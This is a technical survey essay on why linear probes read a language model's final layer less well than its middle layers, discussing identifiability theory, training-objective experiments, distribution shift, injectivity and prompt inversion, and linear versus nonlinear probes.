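In BERT-style models, the prediction head has an extra linear layer, a nonlinear activation function and a layer normalisation before the unembedding matrix. The derivation applies to the output of these steps, but most researchers probe their input, the final hidden state. This state only has to contain the prediction in a form that the small network can extract, and it can contain other information that the network discards. The specialisation argument is therefore weaker for BERT than for GPT.

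The derivation also assumes that the probe reads the state after the final normalisation. Normalisation discards the vector's length, so the loss does not directly constrain it. With RMSNorm, a probe on the raw state computes a weighted sum of centred log-probabilities, multiplied by a factor proportional to that token's vector length, plus an offset. Two contexts with the same predictions can differ in this factor, and a probe can use the difference. The raw state adds only one number per token, or two with layer normalisation, which also removes the mean. This exception applies to the raw-state baseline of Odonnat and colleagues.

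Pooling weakens the result much more. If a researcher averages the normalised states over a text, the probe can read each vocabulary token's average log-probability across positions. In the toy example, the final positions of the first two contexts were indistinguishable, but one position earlier the model was predicting what follows "the share" in one and "the" in the other, so an average over positions would recover the topic.

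This may help explain why, in the tests by Odonnat and colleagues, the last layer did well on topic and badly on sentiment. A text about football probably raises the log-probabilities of football words at most positions, so the shift survives averaging. An opinion may affect predictions mainly where an adjective or a verdict is likely to come next, so averaging dilutes its effect. Comparing pooled and last-token probes on the same tasks could test this conjecture.

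### Linear identifiability

The derivation above concerns one model, but related theory covers how much the final layers of two models can differ when their predictions agree. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, these layers can differ only by an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. Let two models have states $s(x)$ and $s'(x)$ for a text $x$, and token rows $w_v$ and $w'_v$. If they assign the same probabilities, they also agree on the log-ratio between any two tokens $a$ and $b$, in which the softmax denominators cancel:

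$$(w'_a - w'_b)\cdot s'(x) = (w_a - w_b)\cdot s(x).$$

If $d$ pairs of tokens have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, they give $d$ equations whose solution is $s'(x) = A\,s(x)$, with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every text. The diversity condition requires that such pairs exist, and it serves the same purpose as full column rank did above.

A linear probe can absorb $A$ into its weights. Without an L2 penalty, a probe can therefore read any property equally well from the final layer of either model, even if their architectures or random starting weights differ. A property's readability at this layer can change only if the predictions change. This guarantee doesn't extend to the middle layers of two such models, which may work quite differently.

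Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They measured how well the best linear maps could align the vectors of each pair of models, at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these models, because they don't make identical predictions, but the result is what we would expect if the objective constrains the last layer most tightly.

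*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes two of the assumptions, the diversity condition and the equal number of dimensions. It splits each state into a part that affects the predictions and a part that doesn't. If two models have the same next-token distributions, an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect the predictions. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily, even nonlinearly.

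Marconato and colleagues then apply this to linear probes that predict the model's own answer to a question. For example, when a text is followed by "Is the text written in English?", the model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". The text is linearly probeable for this question if a linear classifier on the model's state before the question reproduces those probabilities. They give conditions under which this holds either for all models with a given next-token distribution or for none of them. The main condition is that the property lies in the part of the state that affects predictions. The theorem doesn't establish which questions are linearly probeable in all of these models.

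Both results require the predictions to agree exactly, which never happens with two separately trained models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly linearly related states. In their construction, the states form one cluster per predicted token, and the two models arrange these clusters differently. As the token rows grow longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same token for each input, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions approaches zero, but the arrangements stay different. With four clusters on a circle, a line can separate two neighbouring clusters from the other two, but not two opposite ones, so a probe that groups tokens in pairs could succeed on one model and fail on the other.

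Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar final-layer vectors in image classifiers with similar accuracy. They proved that the vectors become similar when the models are close under a stricter distance based on the variation of log-probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continues this work. These results don't affect the single-model derivation, because it doesn't compare models.

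None of these theorems covers the middle layers. Lee and colleagues criticise using softmax-based theory to justify claims about those layers, because the theory describes only the vector that goes directly into the unembedding matrix. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends identifiability to internal layers, but its guarantee depends on how much the map from the layer to the output stretches or shrinks small distances. If the later blocks discard information, they shrink some distances to zero, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases where the specialisation argument applies most.

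### Contexts with similar continuations

In ordinary classification, specialisation can reach an extreme called neural collapse. When a network trains long past zero training error, the last-layer vectors of each class converge to a single point, so differences within a class, such as the breed of a dog in the class "dog", disappear from that layer.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers expect this, and language modelling violates all of them. There should be at most $d + 1$ classes, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The classes should be equally common, but tokens are not. Similar inputs should have the same label, but in TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, only about three quarters of the sequences that begin "Once upon a time" continue with a comma. Training should also continue towards zero loss,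 but large language models are typically trained for at most a few passes over their data.

Wu and Papyan trained small next-token models on TinyStories, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, and grouped the final states by the token that actually came next. The spread within each group, relative to the distance between groups, shrank as the models grew and trained for longer. Models with less spread tended to have lower loss on held-out text. This relationship was much weaker among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, where spread explained about 19% of the variation in loss.

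Wu and Papyan measured a tendency towards collapse, which was far from complete. Their models were much smaller than those in the probe benchmarks, and they didn't test downstream tasks. Still, as expected from the specialisation argument, final states cluster more tightly by next token in models that are better at predicting it.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) give the corresponding theory in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They group contexts by the set of tokens that ever follow them in the training data, ignoring how often each token occurs. They prove that the final states of contexts with the same set converge in direction, so their cosine similarity approaches 1.

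This is consistent with the derivation above, even though two such contexts can have different next-token probabilities and so need different states. The proof splits the logits into two perpendicular components. One separates the tokens that can follow from those that never do. It keeps growing as the impossible tokens' probabilities approach zero, because the softmax can't output exactly zero. The other component encodes the relative frequencies of the possible tokens and stays finite.

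The rising and falling contexts in the toy example have the same possible continuations. With a bigger vocabulary, their states might share a large third coordinate that rules out all the other tokens, making them $(0.69, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 0.69, 10)$. Their cosine similarity is then 0.995, but a probe with weights $(1, -1, 0)$ separates them as well as before, just as a probe could separate the two reviews that shared a large coordinate.

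The proof makes the strong assumptions that training can choose each context's state freely, regardless of what a transformer can compute, and that the state has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't meet the second condition, since it has about 31 tokens for every dimension. The result also describes the limit of vanishing regularisation, which stands in for very long training. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions and a 104-token vocabulary, trained until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the theoretical minimum.

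Large models don't get near that minimum. Most long contexts in a real corpus occur only once, so each has a single recorded continuation. A model at the minimum would have memorised all these continuations, and contexts that happened to precede the same word would share one direction. To generalise, a model has to spread its probability over the plausible next words, and their log-probabilities preserve differences between contexts that full collapse would erase.

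## Do experiments show that the training objective is responsible?

The derivation shows what the training objective requires of the final state, but not how much of the measured gap this requirement explains. The last layer also comes after more computation than the middle layers, and its raw vectors tend to be longer. To test the objective's role, researchers have to change the objective, or the last layer's position relative to it, and keep everything else the same.

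### One architecture, three objectives

Voita and colleagues came close to this ideal in 2019. They trained six-layer transformers with 512-dimensional vectors on the same text and from the same starting weights. They trained one on next-token prediction, one on masked language modelling, and one as the encoder of a translation system, which processes the source sentence before a decoder writes the translation. The results held across different starting weights, languages and amounts of data.

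They first measured how much a token's vector reveals about which token is in the input at that position. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. The cluster label $C$ then stood in for the vector, and its mutual information with the token $X$ is

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}.$$

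Suppose there are four equally common tokens. If each cluster contains only one of them, the label identifies the token and the mutual information is 2 bits. It falls to 1 bit if each cluster is an even mixture of two tokens, and to zero if each is an even mixture of all four.

Information about the input token fell steadily with depth in the next-token model and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, as the model used context to reconstruct the token's identity.

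The masked model received unaltered text in this test, so the input token was also the correct prediction. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues looked at positions where a random token had replaced the original. Information about the random token fell with depth, while information about the original rose. In the next-token model, information about the current token likewise fell as information about the next one rose.

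The translation encoder is a useful control because no output stage follows its last layer. The decoder attends to that layer's vectors, so they supply information to other positions, as middle-layer vectors do in a language model. If a language model's final layer loses other information because it serves a single prediction, the encoder should lose little, and it did. But translation also depends on which words the source contains, so training on it would favour keeping token identity even if that explanation were wrong.

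Grammatical labels allow a comparison within a single model. A CCG supertag is a label that records which phrases a word combines with on its left and right. Voita and colleagues checked whether nearby vectors belonged to words with the same label. In the next-token model, agreement on the left half of the label rose through the lower layers and then declined, while agreement on the right half, which concerns words still to come, was increasing. The text and model were the same for both halves, so the difference must come from their relevance to the prediction.

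The three models weren't perfectly matched. The next-token model could see only words to the left, and the masked model trained for a million steps while the others trained until they converged. Voita and colleagues also warn that mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions. They checked the result by counting how many of a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same token, and got very similar curves. However, both methods rely on distances between raw vectors, so they could miss information that a linear probe would find.

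Larger models are harder to compare because they differ in more ways. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compares next-token models with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text over several steps, and identifies separating the effects of the objective from those of architecture and initialisation as a central difficulty. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reduced this problem by studying 7-billion-parameter next-token models before and after further training with a masked-diffusion objective. The relevant computation moved to earlier layers on tasks that depend on the whole text, but stayed largely where it was on tasks that depend mainly on the preceding words. The objective can therefore change which layers of a large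 model carry out a computation, though this experiment didn't measure what a probe can read from the last layer.

### Linear probes at every layer

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of several models, including two sizes of BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, a 12-layer next-token model from 2018. These three models normalise the vectors at the end of every block, so comparisons between their layers don't mix raw and normalised vectors.

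| Task | GPT (12 layers) | BERT base (12 layers) | BERT large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sentence into short phrases | 86.1 (7) → 82.4 | 92.6 (7) → 89.4 | 93.6 (14) → 83.3 |
| Named entities | 58.1 (12) → 58.1 | 82.7 (9) → 80.6 | 84.4 (17) → 74.8 |
| Grammatical errors | 33.1 (7) → 30.8 | 43.3 (11) → 39.9 | 46.5 (19) → 41.3 |
| Phrases joined by a conjunction | 33.1 (8) → 25.2 | 43.9 (9) → 39.3 | 47.8 (17) → 34.4 |
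| Whether two words are semantically linked | 86.0 (9) → 81.9 | 86.7 (9) → 82.7 | 88.1 (17) → 78.2 |
| Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | 76.1 (5) → 70.4 | 76.9 (11) → 76.8 | 81.1 (21) → 79.4 |

*Best layer's score, with the layer in brackets, followed by the last layer's score. All scores are out of 100, but the metric varies by task.*

Several of these gaps are much larger than the half-point average for recent language models on text classification. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores can't explain them, because the scores decline steadily over many layers. For example, BERT large's score for dividing sentences into phrases fell at every layer from the 14th to the last.

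BERT large's part-of-speech scores fit the idea that a masked model rebuilds the token near the top. If the last layer's vector is again mostly about which token is present, a probe there should do little better than one on the input embeddings, which contain no context. The probe on the input embeddings scored 89.8. The score peaked at 96.7 in the middle layers and fell to 92.6 at the last layer, about the same as at the first. On CCG supertags, though, the last layer scored 87.7, far above the input embeddings' 71.1, so it still held plenty of context that a probe could use.

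The two BERT models had the same objective and training text, but probe performance dropped much more by the final layer in the larger one on most of these tasks. The objective alone therefore can't determine the size of the drop, and depth or width must matter too.

### Language modelling as a probing task

Liu and colleagues suspected that as a fixed-size vector becomes more specific to the pretraining task, it has less room for general features. To measure this specificity, they used language modelling as a probing task, training new softmax classifiers on each frozen layer of three versions of ELMo to predict the next and previous tokens. They considered a layer more specific if its classifiers had lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy.

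Two versions used LSTMs, one with two layers and one with four. In both, perplexity fell towards the top layer, although the first two layers of the four-layer model were almost equal. The lowest LSTM layer was consistently the best source for other tasks. In the third version, a six-layer transformer, perplexity varied irregularly across the middle layers. It was lowest at the top layer, as expected, since that layer fed the original output stage.

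That top layer also did poorly on other tasks. When the probe had to find phrases joined by a conjunction, its score dropped from 38.5 at the fourth layer to 29.2 at the sixth. In this transformer, specialisation was clear at the top but didn't build up layer by layer. Across all three versions, Liu and colleagues found that the layers better suited to language modelling tended to do worse on the other probing tasks. This correlation in a small set of models doesn't establish that gaining one kind of information pushes out another.

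"Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations" also varied the training objective directly, but only in a two-layer LSTM. The network was trained on the same newspaper text each time, either on language modelling or on one of eleven labelled tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging. Averaged over the target tasks, the second layer did worse than the first under ten of the twelve objectives, by up to 1.7 points. Language modelling gave the best average results, but training on a closely related task often worked better for an individual target. The upper layer's disadvantage therefore isn't limited to language modelling, at least in this small recurrent network.

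### Adding layers after the probe

If the last layer is a poor source for probes because it feeds directly into the output stage, adding layers between the probed layer and the loss should help. He, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on images in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). Their model divides an image into square patches and hides 75% of them. A 24-block encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. After training, they discarded the decoder and trained a probe on the encoder's output to identify the object in the image.

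| Decoder blocks | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| 12 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Kaiming He and colleagues trained masked autoencoders with the same encoder architecture, images and objective, and found that increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised the linear probe's accuracy by 8 points. They explain that the last few layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. When the decoder is deep, it contains those layers and is discarded after training, so the encoder's output can stay more abstract. Decoder depth matters little for fine-tuning, which can adapt the encoder's last layers to the new task.

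Each row comes from a separate training run, so a deeper decoder might have produced a better encoder. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) provides some evidence against this. In its experiments, more layers reduced the reconstruction error, but a lower error didn't imply a more accurate linear probe. A more direct check would be to probe the earlier layers of the encoder trained with a one-block decoder. If He and colleagues are right, probe accuracy should peak a few blocks before the end of the encoder.

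An 8-point gain in images doesn't imply a similar gain in language. As He and colleagues point out, pixels are less abstract than the objects a classifier looks for, whereas words already carry a lot of meaning. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020) provides some evidence from language models. Many models use one table for both the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix. The paper separates the two, enlarges the unembedding matrix, and reports that this keeps the last layers from over-specialising in the pretraining task.

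### Changing what the next token has to be

A prompt can also change what the final state has to predict without changing the trained model. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptEOL, which inserts each sentence into a template ending in `means in one word: "`. *Token Prepending* (2024) confirms that PromptEOL uses the last layer's vector at the final token.

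One example is the sentence "A jockey riding a horse." With the full template, the token whose vector had the highest dot product with the final state was the one for "equestrian". Without the words "in one word", the top token was one like "The", because a long explanation usually begins with an article. Removing those few words changed the final state from reflecting the sentence's meaning to reflecting the start of an explanation, as we would expect if it encodes next-token log-probabilities.

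The prompted vectors worked well with linear probes. Logistic regression on the final state of LLaMA 13B averaged 91.7% on seven classification datasets, compared with 91.6% for ST5, a 4.8-billion-parameter encoder further trained to produce sentence embeddings. Jiang and colleagues also found that prompting worked better than averaging the output tokens in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

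A masked model was just as sensitive to the prompt. When BERT filled the blank in a template ending in "means ____.", cosine similarities between the resulting vectors had a correlation of 73.4 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings. Removing the full stop reduced the correlation to 33.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the full stop had made BERT condense the meaning into a single word. These scores are based on cosine similarity, so the drop might be smaller for a trained probe.

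These experiments show that the final layer isn't inherently a poor source of features. Its contents depend on what the model has to predict next, and a suitable prompt can make that prediction depend on the property of interest. We can't tell from these experiments how a middle layer would perform with the same prompt, or how much of the improvement over averaging comes from using a single, well-chosen token.

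### Fine-tuning removes the late decline

Fine-tuning replaces the original objective with the probe's own task. Odonnat and colleagues tested its effect on a 12-layer vision transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. They probed every layer before and after fine-tuning the model separately on each of four datasets: flower photographs, Cifar10 (small images of animals and vehicles), and two corrupted versions of Cifar10, one with altered contrast and one with speckle noise.

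Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the flowers and the clean Cifar10 images, while middle layers had a growing advantage on the corrupted ones. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers on all four datasets. Joeres and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they fine-tuned a protein model.

Depth itself doesn't explain why the last layer is worse, since fine-tuning improved that layer without changing the depth. But fine-tuning taught the model the probe's classes and also trained it on the probe's kind of images, and either could have caused the improvement.

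### Supervised vision models and distribution shift

*Layer by layer, module by module*, a study of vision transformers, concludes that the strength of middle layers comes primarily from distribution shift, a mismatch between the pretraining data and the probe's data. According to the study, researchers at first attributed this strength to next-token-style training, but it also appears in models trained on labelled images and in models trained with discriminative self-supervision, which learn by comparing images, without labels.

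Odonnat and colleagues examined this by training logistic regressions on 18 datasets, most with thousands of training images, using 15 vision models from four families. One family had supervised training, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) were self-supervised, and the fourth, AIMv2, learned to predict image patches and text in sequence. On Quickdraw, a set of simple sketches, middle layers clearly beat the last layer in each family's 307-million-parameter model. Odonnat and colleagues also cite Bolya and colleagues (2025), who found that the best embeddings of contrastive vision models, which learn to give matching inputs similar vectors, were in middle layers.

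They compared each dataset's average gain from the best probing location with its "transfer difficulty", defined as the average error of the last-layer probe. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings of the datasets, was 0.87, so the datasets on which the last-layer probe made the most errors tended to gain the most from probing elsewhere.

This number is weaker evidence for distribution shift than it seems, because the last layer's error both defines a dataset's difficulty and limits the possible gain. A model that already classifies 99.6% of flowers correctly can't improve by more than 0.4 points. When we measure the gain as the share of the last layer's errors that the best location removes, the pattern disappears for the four 307-million-parameter models. For the supervised model it even tends to reverse: the best location removed about 53% of the errors on flowers but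 only 7% on Quickdraw. A dataset can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to pretraining, such as having many similar classes.

The gain also doesn't measure the effect of layer choice alone, because the best location could be any of eight reading points in any block. The most common best location was the activation inside the feedforward network, most often in the final block. On average, the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 31.9% of the full gain.

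A test with corrupted images is more persuasive because the ten classes and the pretrained models stayed the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the same images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption became stronger, the gain from probing at the best location grew and the best depth moved earlier. However, stronger corruption made the test images differ more from both the probes' training images and the pretraining data, so the result combines two kinds of shift. The comparison before fine-tuning avoids this problem because its probes were also trained on corrupted images, and the middle layers still gained an advantage.

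Pretraining that covers more of the world should make downstream images more familiar and shrink the gain. The gain did shrink across the four model families as the number of pretraining image tokens grew. The best location removed 15.7% of the errors for the supervised models (about 0.25 trillion tokens), 12.1% for DINOv2 (1.75 trillion), 10.8% for AIMv2 (3.15 trillion) and 7.6% for DINOv3 (3.90 trillion). AIMv2, the only family trained on next-item prediction, fell between the two self-supervised ones, so that objective didn't stand out. Four families are too few to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of its quality, the architecture and the objective, and Odonnat and colleagues describe these findings as observational rather than causal.

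### Do the two explanations compete?

These explanations compete only if specialisation means something peculiar to next-token prediction. The vision results are evidence against that narrow version, but not against the broader claim that late layers keep the information their training objective requires, because labelled classification is an objective too. A model trained on ImageNet-21K also ends in a softmax classifier, so its final state has to support a particular set of predictions. Flower species overlap with the ImageNet classes, so a last layer organised around those classes should work well for classifying flowers. For sketches or noisy images, the distinctions that helped during pretraining may be less useful, or the late layers may compute them less reliably.

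Distribution shift alone doesn't explain why the last layer should perform worse than the middle ones, since all of them process the same unfamiliar input. Specialisation could explain the difference. Odonnat and colleagues cite earlier work on a "tunnel effect", in which the later layers of a classifier compress vectors whose classes are already linearly separable. This compression does little harm on familiar data but hurts performance on unfamiliar data. Another possibility is that errors on unfamiliar input accumulate from block to block, in which case shift could harm the last layer even if it weren't specialised.

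Specialisation can also cause a gap when the data is familiar. He and colleagues trained and probed their autoencoders on the same image collection, ImageNet-1K, and decoder depth still made a difference of 8 points. In the next-token model of Voita and colleagues, the two halves of a grammatical label moved in opposite directions in the same text. A mismatch in the data can't explain either result.

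Conversely, the input can matter a great deal when the objective stays fixed. He and colleagues tried feeding the encoder placeholder tokens for the hidden patches, much as BERT does with hidden words. The encoder therefore trained on inputs full of placeholders but was probed on complete images. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, a larger drop than a shallow decoder caused. A similar mismatch could explain some of the gap in BERT-type models, although it is much milder there because BERT replaces only about 12% of its tokens with placeholders.

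For recent language models, specialisation seems better supported than distribution shift. Their pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens, so product reviews and news articles are familiar text, at least in widely used languages. Yet the middle layers did better than the last layer on sentiment and worse on topic. None of the studies discussed here trained modern language models from scratch with different objectives and then fitted linear probes to every layer, so the share of the gap that comes from the objective remains unmeasured. Another test would take less compute: keep the labels fixed and vary only how familiar the text is, for example by probing sentiment in the same reviews in a common language and in a rare one. If the last layer's disadvantage were the same in both, distribution shift would explain little of it.

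## Is the information gone, or only hard to read linearly?

A low linear probe score at the final layer is consistent with two explanations. Late layers may have discarded information that the training objective doesn't require, in which case no probe could recover it. Or they may have only changed how the information is encoded, in which case a more flexible probe should find what a linear one misses. To tell these apart, researchers have also tried to reconstruct the input from late-layer vectors and have trained stronger probes on them.

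### What a later layer can gain or lose

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what later layers can add. Let $H_\ell$ be the vectors of all the tokens after block $\ell$, and let $Y$ be a property of the text. The next block computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ and its own fixed weights, so the mutual information with $Y$ can't go up:

$$I(Y; H_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; H_\ell).$$

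A later layer can't have more information about the input than an earlier one across the whole sequence of vectors, but a single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. Suppose "river bank" and "savings bank" are equally common. The vector for "bank" starts out identical in both, so it has 0 bits of information about which kind of bank the text means. After attention adds information from the preceding word, the vector can have 1 bit. The sequence as a whole had that bit from the start. In the same way, information about the original token could rise in the top layers of the masked model that Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained.

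An average over tokens can also gain information with depth, because the pooled vector at one layer isn't a function of the pooled vector at the layer before. The data processing inequality applies to each token's vector separately only after the last attention module, when information stops moving between positions. From there on, a token's vector can lose information but can't gain any.

### Different prompts have different final states

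The inequality allows information loss but doesn't imply it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that next-token transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that they give different prompts different vectors at the last token.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. It isn't zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. The proof then shows that gradient descent can't move the weights into the set where the distance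 is zero in a finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a finite context length, starting weights from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails if, for example, two tokens are given exactly the same embedding. It also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. A state of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of them must share a state.

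Such collisions seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, at every layer of several models and found no pair closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. But vectors also get longer with depth, so the larger distances don't show that late states are easier to tell apart.

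Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is right in the strict sense of mutual information, because a state that determines the prompt has as much information about any property of the prompt as the prompt itself. But the proof begins with random weights, so the result also holds for untrained networks, and it holds for shallow networks as well as deep ones. Since it holds equally for every layer, it can't explain why probes do better on some layers than on others.

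An injective map can also place the states of two different contexts very close together. In the toy example with share prices and rivers, two contexts had the state $(0.69, 0)$. Suppose that in a real model one of them were $(0.69001, 0)$. A probe would need a weight of 100,000 to turn that difference into one unit of score, and the L2 penalty would prevent such a weight. Storing the coordinates as 16-bit numbers, which are at least 0.0004 apart near 0.69, would erase the difference. Even if the states were far apart, a linear probe might not be able to read the information. Encryption is also injective, but no linear classifier could find the sentiment of a review in its encrypted text.

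In the same paper, an algorithm called SIPIT rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the vectors at every position of a layer. Once it knows the tokens before a position, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the vector there. Each vector therefore has to identify only one token, given all the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from only the last vector to future work.

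### Rebuilding a prompt from one prediction

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates the question of whether an inverse exists for real text from whether anyone can find it in practice. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues looked for a practical inverse by training a second network to reconstruct a prompt from a single next-token distribution of Llama-2 7B. Under the rank condition, the next-token probabilities determine the normalised final state, so the experiment tests how much of the prompt a network can extract from that one state.

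In a preliminary experiment, Morris and colleagues replaced one word in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the predictions at later positions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions shrank towards zero further from the replaced word, but many bits of the stored 16-bit values still differed. This divergence mostly reflects the likely tokens, so the result suggested that information about the old word was mainly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

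The reconstruction network had 222 million parameters and trained on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens.

| Test prompts | Recovered exactly | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 26.6% | 77.8 | 59.2 |
| Requests for code | 10.5% | 74.9 | 46.2 |
| Requests from Anthropic's assistant data | 6.3% | 55.8 | 25.1 |

*Token F1 measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share. BLEU also takes their order into account. Both are out of 100.*

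A good deal of the prompt survives in one final state, but some of the network's reconstruction comes from what it learned about typical prompts, which lets it fill gaps with plausible wording. In one example, it reproduced the structure of a question about a novel and a literary prize but replaced Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A larger network might also recover more of the prompt than these scores show.

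Extra depth didn't seem to destroy this information. When Morris and colleagues inverted GPT-2 models of different sizes, the BLEU scores differed by less than one point. But reconstruction was poor unless the network received almost the entire distribution, including the unlikely tokens. A linear probe could in principle use those tokens too, but with a few hundred labelled examples it has little chance of finding the right combination. Nazir and colleagues gave their network the distributions from several successive generation steps, which adds information that a probe on one final state doesn't have.

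### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same layer

A more direct test is to train both kinds of probe on the same vectors. If late layers turn linear information into nonlinear information, the nonlinear probe's advantage should grow towards the final layer. Li and Subramani (2025) made this comparison in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, using the residual streams of 25 models. They trained probes to identify a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). The linear probe was a regression with an L2 penalty, and the nonlinear probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

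| Model | 50% depth | 75% depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 66.5 → 80.8 | 56.4 → 71.9 | 50.7 → 62.9 |
| BERT Large | 73.7 → 84.3 | 58.5 → 76.2 | 53.1 → 67.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.7 → 84.4 | 69.0 → 73.4 | 60.9 → 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 → 85.7 | 81.6 → 84.0 | 74.9 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.0 → 90.1 | 65.4 → 88.6 | 59.9 → 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9 → 83.1 | 80.8 → 81.8 | 78.1 → 50.6 |

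*Accuracy in % at identifying English lexemes, first with the linear probe and then with the neural network.*

Li and Subramani conclude that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but their results don't support this for the top layers of most next-token models. Averaged over the 16 such models they tested in English, the neural network probe scored 9.3 points higher than the linear probe at 50% depth and 4.7 points higher at 75%. At the final layer it scored 12.7 points lower on average, and it scored lower in 13 of the 16 models.

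That doesn't mean the final layer is unusually linear, because the neural network isn't strictly the stronger probe. It has to pass everything through 64 numbers, while the linear probe has a full set of weights for every lexeme. The linear weights were also computed with an exact formula, while the network was trained by gradient descent with early stopping. For GPT-2 Small, the network's accuracy dropped from 70.5% at 75% depth to 7.5% at the final layer, where the linear probe still reached 53.0%. The network's drop looks like failed training, and a wider network with standardised inputs might give a very different curve.

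The BERT results are easier to interpret because the neural network scored higher than the linear probe at every depth. Between the middle and the final layer, the linear probe's score fell by 15.8 points in BERT Base and 20.6 in BERT Large, while the network's fell by 17.9 and 16.6. If the late layers had only put word identity into a form that a small network could read, the network's score should have fallen much less than the linear probe's. For inflection, the choice of probe hardly mattered. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the linear probe scored 96.2% and the network 95.8%.

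A nonlinear probe can score much higher than a linear one, as it did when Liu and colleagues tested ELMo on detecting grammatical errors. BERT Large's linear score on that task was almost as high as ELMo's nonlinear score, so BERT may have held similar information in a form that is easier to read linearly. However, ELMo is a recurrent network and its scores come from its best layer, so they aren't evidence about a transformer's final layer.

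### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A nonlinear probe may succeed because it learned the task itself, not because the vectors already represented the answer in a usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors encode the text without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The injectivity result implies that this applies to final states too. With unlimited data and a probe of unlimited expressiveness, the differences in probe accuracy between layers would disappear.

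Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only learn these assignments by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

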